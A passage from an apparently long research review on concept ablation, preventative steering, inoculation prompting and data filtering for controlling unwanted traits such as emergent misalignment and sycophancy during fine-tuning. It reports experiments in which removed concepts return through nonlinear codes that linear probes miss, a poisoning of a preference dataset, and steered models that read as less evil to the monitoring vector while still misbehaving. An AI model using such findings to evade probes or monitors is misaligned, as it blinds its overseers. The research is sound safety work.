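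Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return under the projection in a second pass through the data, so training does not always undo a projection's effect, at least within a short run. Misalignment did re-emerge in Nadaf's second pass under a softer constraint from *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), a penalty that applies only when fine-tuning strengthens chosen features in the direction associated with misalignment. A projection sets the concept's component to exactly zero, whereas under a penalty, training can still strengthen the features if that lowers the task loss enough.

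Other experiments show that the choice of direction can reverse the effect. Drake and Eberstadt found that ablating a misaligned model's own direction roughly halved its misaligned answers, from 21% to 10%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares directions from models trained on different data. Ablating its own direction made a model misaligned by medical advice less misaligned, but ablating a direction from a model misaligned by insecure code made it more so, even though both models started from the same original model. A developer therefore can't assume that a direction from one training run will work in another.

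Subtracting a direction can backfire too. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, its misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. They repeated this with three training seeds, and random directions never raised the rate above its starting level. According to Nadaf's summary of their explanation, subtraction pushes the amount of the concept below zero, and training compensates. The extra amount the model learned to produce would then remain when the subtraction stops. With a projection, training has nothing to compensate for along the removed direction, because the amount there is zero whatever the model does. Adding the direction should have the opposite effect, which is the idea behind preventative steering.

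### How a removed concept comes back

Fel and colleagues worked out how training changes a network after a projection is added, using the simplest network that can respond to one. Each input *x* has several wanted features and one unwanted feature *u*, all independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A first layer turns the input into an activation *z* = *Wx*, the projection *P* = *I* − *AA*ᵀ gives *h* = *Pz*, and a linear head with weights *w* produces the output *ŷ* = *w·h*. The network has already learned to use *u* when the projection begins, and *A* covers the directions that encode *u*.

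Let *W*ᵤ be the column of *W* that writes *u* into the activation, and let *e* = *ŷ* − *y* be the error on an example. Adding a small vector *d* to *W*ᵤ changes the output by *u* × (*Pw*)·*d*. The loss is half the average squared error, so its gradient with respect to *W*ᵤ is E[*eu*] *Pw*, where E means the average over examples. One training step with learning rate *η* therefore adds

Δ*W*ᵤ = −*η* E[*eu*] *Pw*.

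*P* takes out every component along the removed directions, so *Pw* has none. Training therefore leaves the old encoding of *u* unchanged, and the new encoding grows along *Pw*, the direction along which the head already reads the wanted features.

The speed of the return depends on E[*eu*], the correlation between the unwanted feature and the remaining error. Suppose the network had been using *u* with a coefficient of 0.5 and still handles the wanted features perfectly. Just after the projection starts, the output lacks 0.5*u*, so E[*eu*] = −0.5. If *Pw* has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first step adds a new encoding of length 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. The head reads it with strength 1, so the output depends on *u* again with a coefficient of 0.05, a tenth of the original. The missing coefficient is now 0.45, and the next step adds about 0.045. After seven steps, more than half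 of the dependence has returned.

The formula does not contain the amount of *u* that escaped the projection, so removing all of the concept would not be enough to stop it from returning. A more exact projection makes the return start from a lower point but hardly slows it down.

Language models are residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a running sum that later blocks read. Fel and colleagues show that every block below the projection receives the same signal to rebuild the concept. After a projection at a single layer, later blocks can also write into the removed directions again, and attention can bring the concept in from another position in the text. Keeping the directions empty would require projecting after every later block as well. Nadaf's version acted at three of the model's 48 layers.

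### When little drives the return

The network in this derivation is an unfavourable case because the unwanted feature carries information that the wanted features lack. If the wanted features already fit the data, the error is almost uncorrelated with the concept, so E[*eu*] is close to zero and training does little to rebuild the concept. This is an inference from a linear model, and experiments on language models have not measured it. It matches the reasoning about the GCD data, where a model that calculates correctly has no error left for agreement to correct.

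At the start of fine-tuning, though, the model does not yet fit the data, and either rule would reduce the error, so the outcome depends on how quickly training strengthens each one. Fel and colleagues analysed a version of this problem in which the unwanted feature is correlated with a wanted one. After the projection, training first increases the network's reliance on both features. Later it slowly shifts reliance from the wanted feature back to the unwanted one, because only the unwanted one fits the data exactly.

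Fel and colleagues calculated what happens if training stops just before this slow shift begins. When the two features have a correlation of 0.95, the network has regained 53% of its original reliance on the unwanted feature, and only about 2% of the loss that the projection added remains. If the features were unrelated, eliminating the same share of the added loss would have brought back 86% of the reliance. If training continues to convergence, all of the reliance returns in both cases. They conclude that projections suit fine-tuning better than pretraining because fine-tuning runs are short.

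When the correlation is exactly 1, the same formulas show reliance on the unwanted feature climbing back to half its original level and staying there, because nothing in the data favours one feature over the other. This case resembles the GCD confirmation requests, where agreeing and calculating always give the same answer. The calculation assumes that training strengthens both features equally fast, which Fel and colleagues regard as close to the worst case. Still, it suggests that a projection may only shift the balance between two rules that fit the data equally well, without ruling out the unwanted one.

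In the two-layer network, removing the projection after training restores the old encoding's effect on the output, because the head's old weights on the removed directions are also unchanged. If training had fully rebuilt the concept, the old dependence would add to the new one and raise the coefficient from 0.5 to 1.0. Concept ablation fine-tuning normally starts from a model that does not yet show the unwanted behaviour, so the projection preserves little or no connection to it. This suggests that the method is better suited to preventing a new behaviour than to removing an existing one. The old encoding is less well protected in a residual network, because only the output weights of the last block below the projection keep their old component exactly, and changes elsewhere can still alter what that block writes.

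### Projecting the gradient instead

A developer could remove the concept only from the gradient, leaving the activations unchanged. As the pirate example showed, this "will eventually fail", in Goodfire's words, when the data require the concept.

The two-layer network suggests why this is weaker than projecting the activations. If the developer projects the gradient at *z* before it reaches the first layer, that layer gets the same update as before, along *Pw*, so the same new encoding grows. But the forward pass still delivers the old encoding to the head, and the head can learn to use it more. For example, a network might encode *u* with length 1 along the removed direction but not yet use it. With the same error correlation of −0.5 and learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the head's weight on the old encoding by 0.05, and the new encoding contributes another 0.05. If the activations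 were projected instead, only the new encoding would grow.

Nadaf tested a form of gradient projection on the model trained on bad advice. Removing the reckless-speaker directions from the weight gradient left 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without any filtering, and the model learned to give bad advice almost as well as usual. This result is not exactly comparable to the activation experiment, which trained seven kinds of matrix per layer, while this one trained only the two that write into the running sum. Nadaf interprets the result to mean that training installs the reckless character by writing in other directions, and the model then expresses that character through the reckless-speaker directions, so blocking direct writes along them does not prevent it.

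This failure fits Goodfire's claim, since all the texts contain bad advice and no better rule explains them. A better rule does explain the GCD data, on which projecting gradients worked better for Azarbal and colleagues.

Nadaf also tried to remove the reckless-speaker directions from the weights of a model after it had become misaligned. To test the edit, Nadaf added the directions back to the activations in increasing amounts. The edited model's preference for misaligned answers began to rise at the same amount as the unedited model's, but it should have taken a larger amount if the edit had really removed the directions. When Nadaf extracted the directions again from the edited model, about 97% of them lay in the space that the edit had cleared.

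### Refitting the projection

If the concept returns along a new direction, a developer can look for that direction and project it out as well. Fel and colleagues tested this with six wanted features and one unwanted one, in a small residual network that had one nonlinear block below the projection and one above. The best possible accuracy on the task was 79.2% with all the features and 60.8% without the unwanted one. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

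With a fixed projection, the unwanted feature returned within 100 steps. A linear probe could read it perfectly from the projected activations, and the network had regained the best possible accuracy. Computing a new projection at that point did more damage than the first one had. Accuracy fell to 42–56%, below what the wanted features alone allow, because the rebuilt encoding shared a direction with the wanted features and the new projection removed part of both.

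Fel and colleagues then recomputed the projection every 20 steps. For the first few hundred steps, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the unwanted feature each time, and the next projection removed it. After 600 to 800 steps, new projections had little effect. Accuracy just after a new projection was within one percentage point of the best possible in all five runs, so the network was using the feature as fully as before. Just before each new projection, a linear probe explained only 12–27% of the variation in the feature, while a nonlinear probe explained 95–96%.

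The network had started using a nonlinear code. For example, a single ReLU unit could receive the sum of a wanted feature *c* and the unwanted feature *u*. It would output that sum if positive and 0 otherwise.

| *c* | *u* | Output of the unit | Part that changes with *u* | After removing the average effect of *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
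| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When *c* is 2, the output rises and falls with *u*, but when *c* is −2, the unit is off and *u* has no effect. On average, the output changes by half as much as *u*, and a linear projection removes this average effect. The remainder, shown in the last column, rises with *u* when *c* is positive and falls with *u* when *c* is negative. These effects cancel, so a linear probe can't detect *u*. A later layer that also receives *c* can recover *u* by reversing the sign when *c* is negative. The remainder behaves like the product of *c* and *u*, as in the earlier four-point example for nonlinear probes.

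Ordinary ReLU layers already contain this code, so refitting does not create it. In a separate single-run experiment, a nonlinear probe explained 98% of the variation in *u* immediately after the first projection. Repeated refitting strengthens the code and trains the block above to use it. When Fel and colleagues removed that block, so that a linear head received the activations directly, the network could not use the code and its accuracy fell to chance. Each refit had also removed part of the wanted features until nothing useful was left.

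This result gives some support to Nanda's concern about regularly retraining an interpretability tool, though here a nonlinear probe could still read the concept easily. In the single-run experiment, the network rebuilt a linear encoding when refitting happened every 20 steps or less often, and produced the nonlinear code only when it happened every 10 steps or more often. In the five-run experiment, refitting every 20 steps was enough to produce the nonlinear code. Because the threshold varies this much between two toy set-ups, neither value is a guide to how often is too often for a language model.

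### Birds and backgrounds

Fel and colleagues looked for the same effects in DINOv2, a pretrained vision model from Meta, using Waterbirds, a test in which the model classifies birds as landbirds or waterbirds. In their 2,066 training images, every landbird appeared on a land background and every waterbird on a water background, so a model could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. The test set showed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds. The main measure was accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. After ordinary training, it was 51.6%.

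To find the background direction, they placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the difference in activations, which didn't require knowing what kind of bird each one was. They then compared several linear methods for removing the background, including plain projection and LEACE.

When they froze DINOv2 and trained only the classifier on top, these methods brought worst-group accuracy close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. A frozen network cannot build a new encoding. When they trained every layer and applied the removal at the ninth block, it worked less well than penalizing the model's reliance on the background.

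The LEACE probe scores reported earlier, near chance for linear probes but not for a nonlinear one, were measured at this ninth block. LEACE had given land and water images the same average activation, but the two groups still spread around that average in different directions. Linear probe accuracy recovered within two blocks, so later layers had turned the nonlinear information back into a linear form. When Fel and colleagues applied the removal at the last layer instead, the nonlinear probe also failed, which they take as a sign that the background information was gone.

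The ninth-block result is weaker evidence of circumvention than it may seem. A nonlinear probe can find information that was there from the start, as in the toy network, and its success does not show that the classifier uses it. Fel and colleagues also say the result shows that the spread of the activations carries information, but not that the network had learned the toy model's exact code.

The linear probes' low scores also need careful interpretation, because Fel and colleagues applied the probes after the removal step. A probe that reads the removed direction will fail there, whatever training has done to the network. In concept ablation fine-tuning, the finished model has no removal step, so an auditor would probe *z*, not *h*. In the two-layer network, *z* contains the old encoding unchanged, so a probe along the removed direction would still detect the concept. But it would not show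 that the network had built a second encoding during training and now used it too.

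## Why would supplying an unwanted trait during training keep a model from learning it?

Preventative steering, the opposite of concept ablation, supplies the unwanted concept during fine-tuning so that training changes the weights less to produce it, then stops supplying it once training ends. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in a 2025 paper on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate.

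### Making and adding the vector

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with six traits and four models. To make a vector for an "evil" persona, they had a language model answer questions that invite evil answers, first under a prompt to play an evil character and then under a prompt to be the opposite. They used a judge model to discard answers that did not fit. They then ran both sets of answers through the model they planned to train and took the difference between its average activations on the two sets, which gave one vector per layer. Developers usually choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

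During fine-tuning, the developer adds *αv* to every token's activation at that layer. Here *v* keeps its original length, so a strength *α* of 1 adds the whole difference between the two averages.

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil answers, and a judge model scored how evil the result was from 0 to 100. With moderately evil training data, steering at strength 2 cut the score from 34 to 1. With extreme data, it cut the score from 92 to 33, and steering at strength 9 cut it to 3. But steering also interfered with harmless learning. When every evil answer in the data was in capital letters, the unsteered model wrote 99% of its text in capitals, while the model steered at strength 2 wrote 51% in capitals.

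Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, favoured the method because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also found that it preserved accuracy on three models, with MMLU varying by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths. They were less successful at suppressing the traits. Fine-tuning had raised sycophancy and hallucination to 89–100%. At the highest steering strength, 3, sycophancy was still 28–76% and hallucination 70–95%, depending on the model.

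Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors while a model wrote its answers. This lowered both traits to below 6%, but on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, subtracting the hallucination vector reduced coherence to 40%. The two results are not directly comparable, because Tang and colleagues did the subtraction on the original models, which had never trained on the trait data.

### What is left for the weights to learn

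Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain preventative steering with a standard result about training on rewards. Suppose training maximizes a reward *r(x, y)* while a KL penalty of strength *β* keeps the model close to the original one, *π₀*. The best possible policy, meaning the best set of answer probabilities, is

*π\*(y|x)* ∝ *π₀(y|x)* exp(*r(x, y)/β*).

Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the reward is a sum of contributions from different concepts, this factor is a product, with one part for correctness, another for politeness, and so on. Any unwanted trait that the reward favours contributes a part too.

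The arithmetic is simpler with odds because the rescaling cancels out. Suppose the original model shows a trait in one answer out of ten, so the odds are 1:9, and the data favour the trait by a factor of four. Ordinary training multiplies the odds by four, to 4:9, so the trait appears in about 31% of answers. If steering supplies part of this increase, training has to change the weights only enough to produce the rest.

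| Steering multiplies the odds by | Odds when training starts | Factor the weights learn | Odds after steering stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no steering) | 1:9 | 4 | 4:9 |
| 2 | 2:9 | 2 | 2:9 |
| 4 | 4:9 | 1 | 1:9 |
| 8 | 8:9 | 1/2 | 1:18 |

When steering supplies the full factor of 4, the model already shows the trait as often as it appears in the training data, so the weights learn nothing about it and the odds return to 1:9 once steering stops. If steering supplies more than that, the weights learn to counteract it, and the trained model shows the trait less often than the original did.

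The same reasoning covers training on example answers. If *q* is the distribution that the data call for and *πᵤ* is the original model with the trait supplied, then

log(*q/πᵤ*) = log(*q/π₀*) − log(*πᵤ/π₀*).

The left side is what remains to be learned. It equals the full lesson in the data minus the part that steering already provides.

Bhalla and colleagues draw on earlier work in which steering shifts a concept's log-odds in proportion to the steering strength. If one unit of strength doubles the odds, strengths of 1, 2 and 3 multiply them by 2, 4 and 8, the factors in the table. A modest increase in strength can therefore turn too little steering into too much.

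The derivation assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, so that each contributes its own factor. The table also assumes that the vector changes only the unwanted trait and has the same effect on the odds throughout training. If the vector also doubles the odds of a courteous answer, and training on the data alone would leave courtesy unchanged, the weights will learn to halve those odds. The finished model would then be less courteous than the original.

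### How well the explanation fits

If steering makes the training data less surprising, the loss on those data should fall when the vector is added. Grant and colleagues found that this happens only at low strengths. On the extreme evil data, the average loss per token was 3.70 without steering. It was lowest at a strength of 0.75 and rose to 3.97 at strength 2. A random vector of the same length raised it to 3.94, so much of the increase may come from adding any vector of that length. The trained models still became less evil as the strength increased.

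The last row of the table offers an explanation. Because the vector is added at every token, the loss *L* changes with the strength *α* according to

d*L*/d*α* = Σₜ *∇L(hₜ)·v*,

which adds up the gradient's component along *v* over all tokens. Below the strength at which the loss is lowest, training pushes the activations towards the evil direction. Above that strength, the vector supplies more evil than the data call for, and training pushes the activations away from it. At the strengths that protect the model best, steering therefore does more than remove the need to learn the trait.

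The numbers do not match the table exactly, however. At a strength of 0.75, almost nothing is left to learn along the vector, so the trait should stay near its original level, but even at strength 1 the finished model had an evil score of 63. One likely reason is that training can also teach the trait through other directions. When Grant and colleagues trained without steering and deleted the gradient's component along the evil vector at every layer, the score after one pass through the data was 90, the same as without the deletion. Nadaf's gradient projection failed in a similar way.

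Forcing that component to point away from the evil direction reduced the score to 0.5. Forcing it towards the evil direction raised the score to 98, even in a model training on ordinary data. The component's direction therefore affects whether the model learns the trait, but cancelling the component is not enough to prevent it. Forcing the gradient is not a practical substitute for steering, because the model became incoherent when the forcing continued beyond one epoch.

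The pushback should also weaken a trait that the model already has. Suppose a model shows the trait at odds of 4:9, the same as in the data. If steering doubles the odds to 8:9, training halves them to compensate, and the finished model has odds of 2:9. Grant and colleagues tested this by training a model on the extreme data and then training it further on the same data. With steering in the second stage, the evil score ended 61 points lower than without it. This is an advantage over concept ablation, which seems poorly suited to removing an existing behaviour.

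### Poisoning a post-training dataset

Bhalla and colleagues compared steering with three other interventions on Llama-3.1-8B. They used Dolci, a public dataset with one part for training on example answers and another for DPO on pairs of answers. They chose five traits:

- working the word "goblin" into answers
- an exaggeratedly cheerful tone
- avoiding positions on contested questions
- bureaucratic formality
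- overconfidence

For each trait, they rewrote the answers to about 5% of the prompts in the first part and generated new answer pairs for about 5% of the prompts in the second. In each pair, the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected one did not. These changes were enough to teach all five traits. In the goblin experiment, half of the answers to one set of test prompts mentioned goblins.

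They then repeated the DPO stage with one of four interventions. Steering supplied the trait through a vector, and inoculation prompting through an instruction in the prompt. Token filtering removed the words that a classifier associated with the trait, and reward shaping subtracted a trait score from the reward. All four reduced the traits substantially. Token filtering did worst on traits such as cheerfulness and formality, which are spread across a whole answer rather than confined to a few words. The researchers did not include removing every poisoned example, because that would have restored the clean dataset.

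For DPO, they describe a form of steering that adds a term to the loss for each pair:

−log *σ*(*βΔ* + *λA*), where *σ(z)* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

*Δ* measures how far training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one, and *A* measures how far steering alone favours it. *Δ* is 0 before training, so the update's strength is initially proportional to *σ*(−*λA*), which is 0.5 without steering and 0.12 when *λA* is 2. The model therefore learns about a quarter as much from a pair whose preference the trait already explains. It also learns less of anything useful in the pair, because the term weakens the whole update.

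The poisoning experiment was an easy test, since the researchers knew which trait they had added and could write clean examples of it. Results were more mixed for problems that the original Dolci dataset causes. DPO on Dolci makes models comply with harmful requests more often. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement here, and the researchers dropped it. Steering towards refusal on the preferred answers also worked poorly, but steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better. Some of those rejected answers were refusals, which the data taught the model to avoid.

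Reward shaping reduced harmful compliance most consistently, but a large penalty can lower general accuracy. Reward shaping also uses a concept score as a training signal, so the earlier concerns about penalized detectors apply if the score comes from the model being trained. Concepts that occur together were a problem for all the methods. For example, trying to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often changed other kinds too.

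### Supplying the trait in words

Inoculation prompting needs no access to activations. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model, tested without that instruction, answered in English and often in capitals. With an instruction to use capitals instead, the model learned Spanish but not capitals.

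Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, which contained insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. This is also the explanation for steering, but it fits the losses better for instructions than for steering. Grant and colleagues found that evil instructions reduced the loss on evil data from 3.70 to 3.36.

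Another explanation is that the model learns to show the trait when the instruction is present. If so, almost any instruction should work, because the model could use any of them as a cue. Tan and colleagues found that an irrelevant instruction did not protect a model against insecure code. They also found that a prompt based on a made-up association worked only after the model had learned the association. Grant and colleagues similarly found that random and neutral instructions left at least 95% of the trait in place.

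But the model also seems to learn some association between the trait and the training context. When Grant and colleagues tested models under a different system prompt from the one used in training, most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared. They also found that one fixed instruction protected a model better than three that alternated at random, possibly because it is an easier cue to learn.

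Supplying a trait carries another risk in reinforcement learning, where the model writes the answers it trains on. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that an instruction to misbehave can lead the model to explore more bad strategies. They also cite an experiment in a company's production training where inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%, so this risk does not always outweigh the benefit.

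### Supplying it with an adapter

An instruction cannot supply a trait that the model refuses to show or has not yet learned. Riché and colleagues therefore train a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns the task. They then discard the first adapter. In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model did not know. The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher, and the method achieved this even though the training data contained no unencoded French. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher.

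Nine experiments compared several methods on data that contained both a wanted and an unwanted trait. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave better trade-offs between the two traits than concept ablation, and the adapters did better still. The methods that suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly usually lost more of the wanted one. The confidence intervals were wide and the results varied greatly between experiments, so the ranking may not apply to other data.

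### Wrong vectors and side effects

To work, steering needs a vector that captures the trait in the data. On the evil data, a random vector left 98% of the trait in place, and a vector for sycophancy left 95%. Even a vector derived from examples of the right trait can fail. Grant and colleagues' hallucination vector reduced hallucination scores only from 99 to 86 on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 99.2 to 98.5 on Qwen3-4B. On Qwen3-4B, training was pushing the activations away from that vector before steering began, so the model was probably learning to hallucinate through other directions.

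A developer can measure this push before fine-tuning, so the check takes little compute. It correctly predicted that the evil vector would help against sycophancy but that the sycophancy vector would not help against evil. However, the push also looked favourable in the hallucination experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, which failed, so the check is not a guarantee. The examples used to build the vector also matter. In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani and colleagues (2026) found that on the GCD data, a sycophancy vector built from prompts similar to the training data worked better than inoculation prompting, while one built from other prompts worked worse.

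A vector can also affect behaviour that the developer did not mean to change. Tang and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test. All three models complied much more often after fine-tuning on hallucinated answers, and steering with the hallucination vector reversed most of the increase.

| Model | Harmful compliance without steering | With steering at strength 3 | Hallucination with steering at strength 3 |
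|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 22% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 6% | 70% |

Steering therefore changed refusals more than it changed hallucination. This could happen if the hallucination vector also makes a model more willing to comply, so that the model learns to resist both during training. The side effect was welcome here, but results with the sycophancy vector were mixed. Llama's compliance on HarmBench rose from 8% to 12%, and Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with unsafe requests from another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run. These changes did not show up in MMLU scores or coherence.

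The supplied trait can also remain tied to the training context. The odds calculation already implies that the trait should return when the developer supplies it again. In the third row of the table, restoring the vector or the instruction raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, exactly as it would in the original model. It is more concerning if the trait returns under prompts that would not have produced it in the original model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) reports such returns after inoculation prompting, when a test prompt resembled the training context.

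Samyani and colleagues found that steering usually left a weaker link to the inoculation prompt than training with that prompt did. But some of this evidence is thin. As a commenter pointed out, the tests of emergent misalignment used only eight questions, and even the models trained without protection gave misaligned answers just 1.4% or 2.6% of the time.

### Reading the vector afterwards

Neither steering nor inoculation prompting rewards a model for a low probe score, but steering adds the same vector that a monitor might read. Grant and colleagues measured how far each finished model's activations pointed in the evil direction with steering switched off. The average rose by 5.7 from the original model's level after ordinary training on evil data and by 2.2 after inoculation prompting, but fell by 7.0 after preventative steering. A monitor using this average would rate the steered model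 as less evil than the original. Yet on the extreme data, a model trained with steering at the usual strength still had an evil score of 33, while a model trained on ordinary answers scored 0.

The odds calculation suggests that this happens because the weights learn to produce less of the concept along the vector's direction while the vector is present, and the reduction remains when the vector is removed. Other directions can still carry the trait. Bhalla and colleagues saw a related change after their first version of steering towards refusal. The original refusal vector had less effect on the finished model. A new vector computed from that model also had less effect, though the drop was smaller.

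These results concern the average reading and how strongly a vector can change behaviour, not whether a refitted probe could still separate evil answers from harmless ones. But a developer who steers with a persona vector and then monitors the model with the same vector should at least reset the alarm threshold, using labelled answers from the finished model.

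## Can interpretability improve the choice of training data?

Ablation and steering alter the model's activations and leave the training data unchanged. A developer could instead change the data, for example by removing answer pairs that teach an unwanted trait. Finding those pairs by reading is impractical, because a preference dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of them. Interpretability tools can predict which traits a dataset will teach, and they can find the examples or words that teach a trait the developer already knows about.

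### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Bhalla and colleagues built an audit for preference data and applied it to the original version of Dolci, the dataset from their poisoning experiments. They ran an SAE over the preferred and rejected answers in each pair and recorded which features were more active in the preferred one. They grouped features that tend to be active together, because single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour.

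Let *uᵢ* measure how much more a group of features appears in the preferred answer of pair *i* than in the rejected one. For a set *S* of pairs whose prompts share a theme, the audit computes

*Δ* = (mean of *uᵢ* inside *S*) − (mean of *uᵢ* outside *S*).

Suppose the preferred answers score 0.30 higher on refusal features when the request is dangerous, and 0.05 higher for other requests. Then *Δ* is 0.25, and the data probably train the model to refuse dangerous requests. If *Δ* were 0.25 for requests for everyday advice instead, that would suggest the data train it to refuse too much. We could not distinguish these cases using an average over the whole dataset.

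A second version of the audit starts from a group of answer features and looks for the parts of the dataset that most reward or discourage those features. It keeps only effects that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data. Both versions run a statistical test on each effect and show a person a ranked list, with sample prompts and descriptions written by a language model.

To check the predictions, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The version that starts from answer features explained 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed. The version that starts from prompts explained 58%, partly because its themes often cover only about 0.1% of the data. Both checks used prompts from Dolci, so they are weaker evidence about how the model behaves on other prompts.

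The audit also found pairs in which the preferred answer complies with an unsafe request. These pairs may explain why models comply with harmful requests more often on standard jailbreak tests after DPO on Dolci. The models also refuse fewer harmless requests, so part of the change is a general increase in compliance.

Starting from prompts turned up four rarer problems:

- flattering replies to speculative physics theories
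- fan fiction on questionable themes
- naming the benchmark that a question came from
- adding links to answers on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented

All four behaviours increased during DPO. The best intervention for each reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. For fan fiction, the researchers used a text search to remove matching examples, but DPO still strengthened the behaviour. They then found many more similar examples in the data from the earlier stage, where the model trains on example answers. They suggest that DPO amplified something the model had already learned, in which case cleaning only the preference data would not be enough.

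The interventions worked better on formatting, where token filtering and reward shaping largely restored the model's pre-DPO habits with little loss of accuracy. The side effects on other kinds of formatting depended on the tool. A linear probe for bold text behaved like a general style detector, while SAE features had fewer side effects but removed less of the targeted habit. This may be because the SAE had split "bold" into several features and the filter used only some of them.

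### Scoring examples along a direction

If the developer already has a direction *v* for a trait, the simplest score for a training answer is the projection of its average activation onto *v*. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that in the persona vectors paper by Chen and colleagues, these projections correlated strongly with the personality changes that fine-tuning caused. However, an example with a high projection may not change the model. If the trait is flattery, for instance, and the model's own answer to the same prompt would have been just as flattering, the model has little flattery to learn from the example. The projection is therefore most informative when compared with that of the model's own answer.

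A preference pair comes with a comparison built in. Xiao and Aranguri represent each pair by the difference between the average activations on its two answers:

*v_pair* = (preferred answer) − (rejected answer).

The vector for a change in behaviour is also a difference between activations, those on an answer that shows the new behaviour and those on an answer from before training. A pair's score is the cosine of the angle between its own vector and the behaviour vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. All the activations come from the model as it was before DPO.

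The researchers used the method on OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Nobody had planted this behaviour. The researchers found it by clustering training pairs and test prompts whose vectors pointed in similar directions. They then ranked all 378,341 pairs, removed the highest-scoring ones and repeated the DPO training. When no pairs were removed, the model complied with 7.6% of the test requests.

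| Pairs removed | Random choice | Activation score | Gradient-based score | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% |

The activation score was best only when the most pairs were removed, but it was much cheaper, at about $30 for the whole dataset compared with $320 for the gradient-based score and $500 for the judge. The reported uncertainty covers differences between prompts but not between training runs, and the scatter in the random column suggests that small differences are unreliable. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs reduced compliance to 1.7%, a better result than removing those pairs, but it also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 72.5% to about 68%.

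The highest-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests with a compliant answer marked as preferred, so a person who read them would have seen the problem. The method also needs a model that has already learned the unwanted behaviour, as the original form of concept ablation does.

### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered the data used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. As a stand-in for removing dangerous capabilities, they tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model while preserving related knowledge such as biology.

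To label individual tokens, the researchers took an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B and had language models describe its features and pick out the medical ones, of which there were about 600. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any medical activation, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Running the SAE over the full training text would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and used it to train a small classifier.

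During pretraining, researchers either ignored the loss on medical tokens, which the model could still read as context, or replaced those tokens with a placeholder. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, using the placeholder was much more effective than removing whole documents. A model trained on unfiltered text could match the placeholder model's loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document removal. The models with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, lost a little accuracy in biology and none in more distant subjects.

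A new linear probe separated medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The filtered models were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that these models can detect that a text is unlike their training data without having learned much about its subject. That may be enough for a monitor to flag a whole subject, but not to make distinctions within it.

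### When no example shows the trait

In the compliance and medical experiments, some examples visibly contained what the researchers wanted to remove. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a case where none visibly did. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged the answer, for example by claiming that an expert disagreed. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

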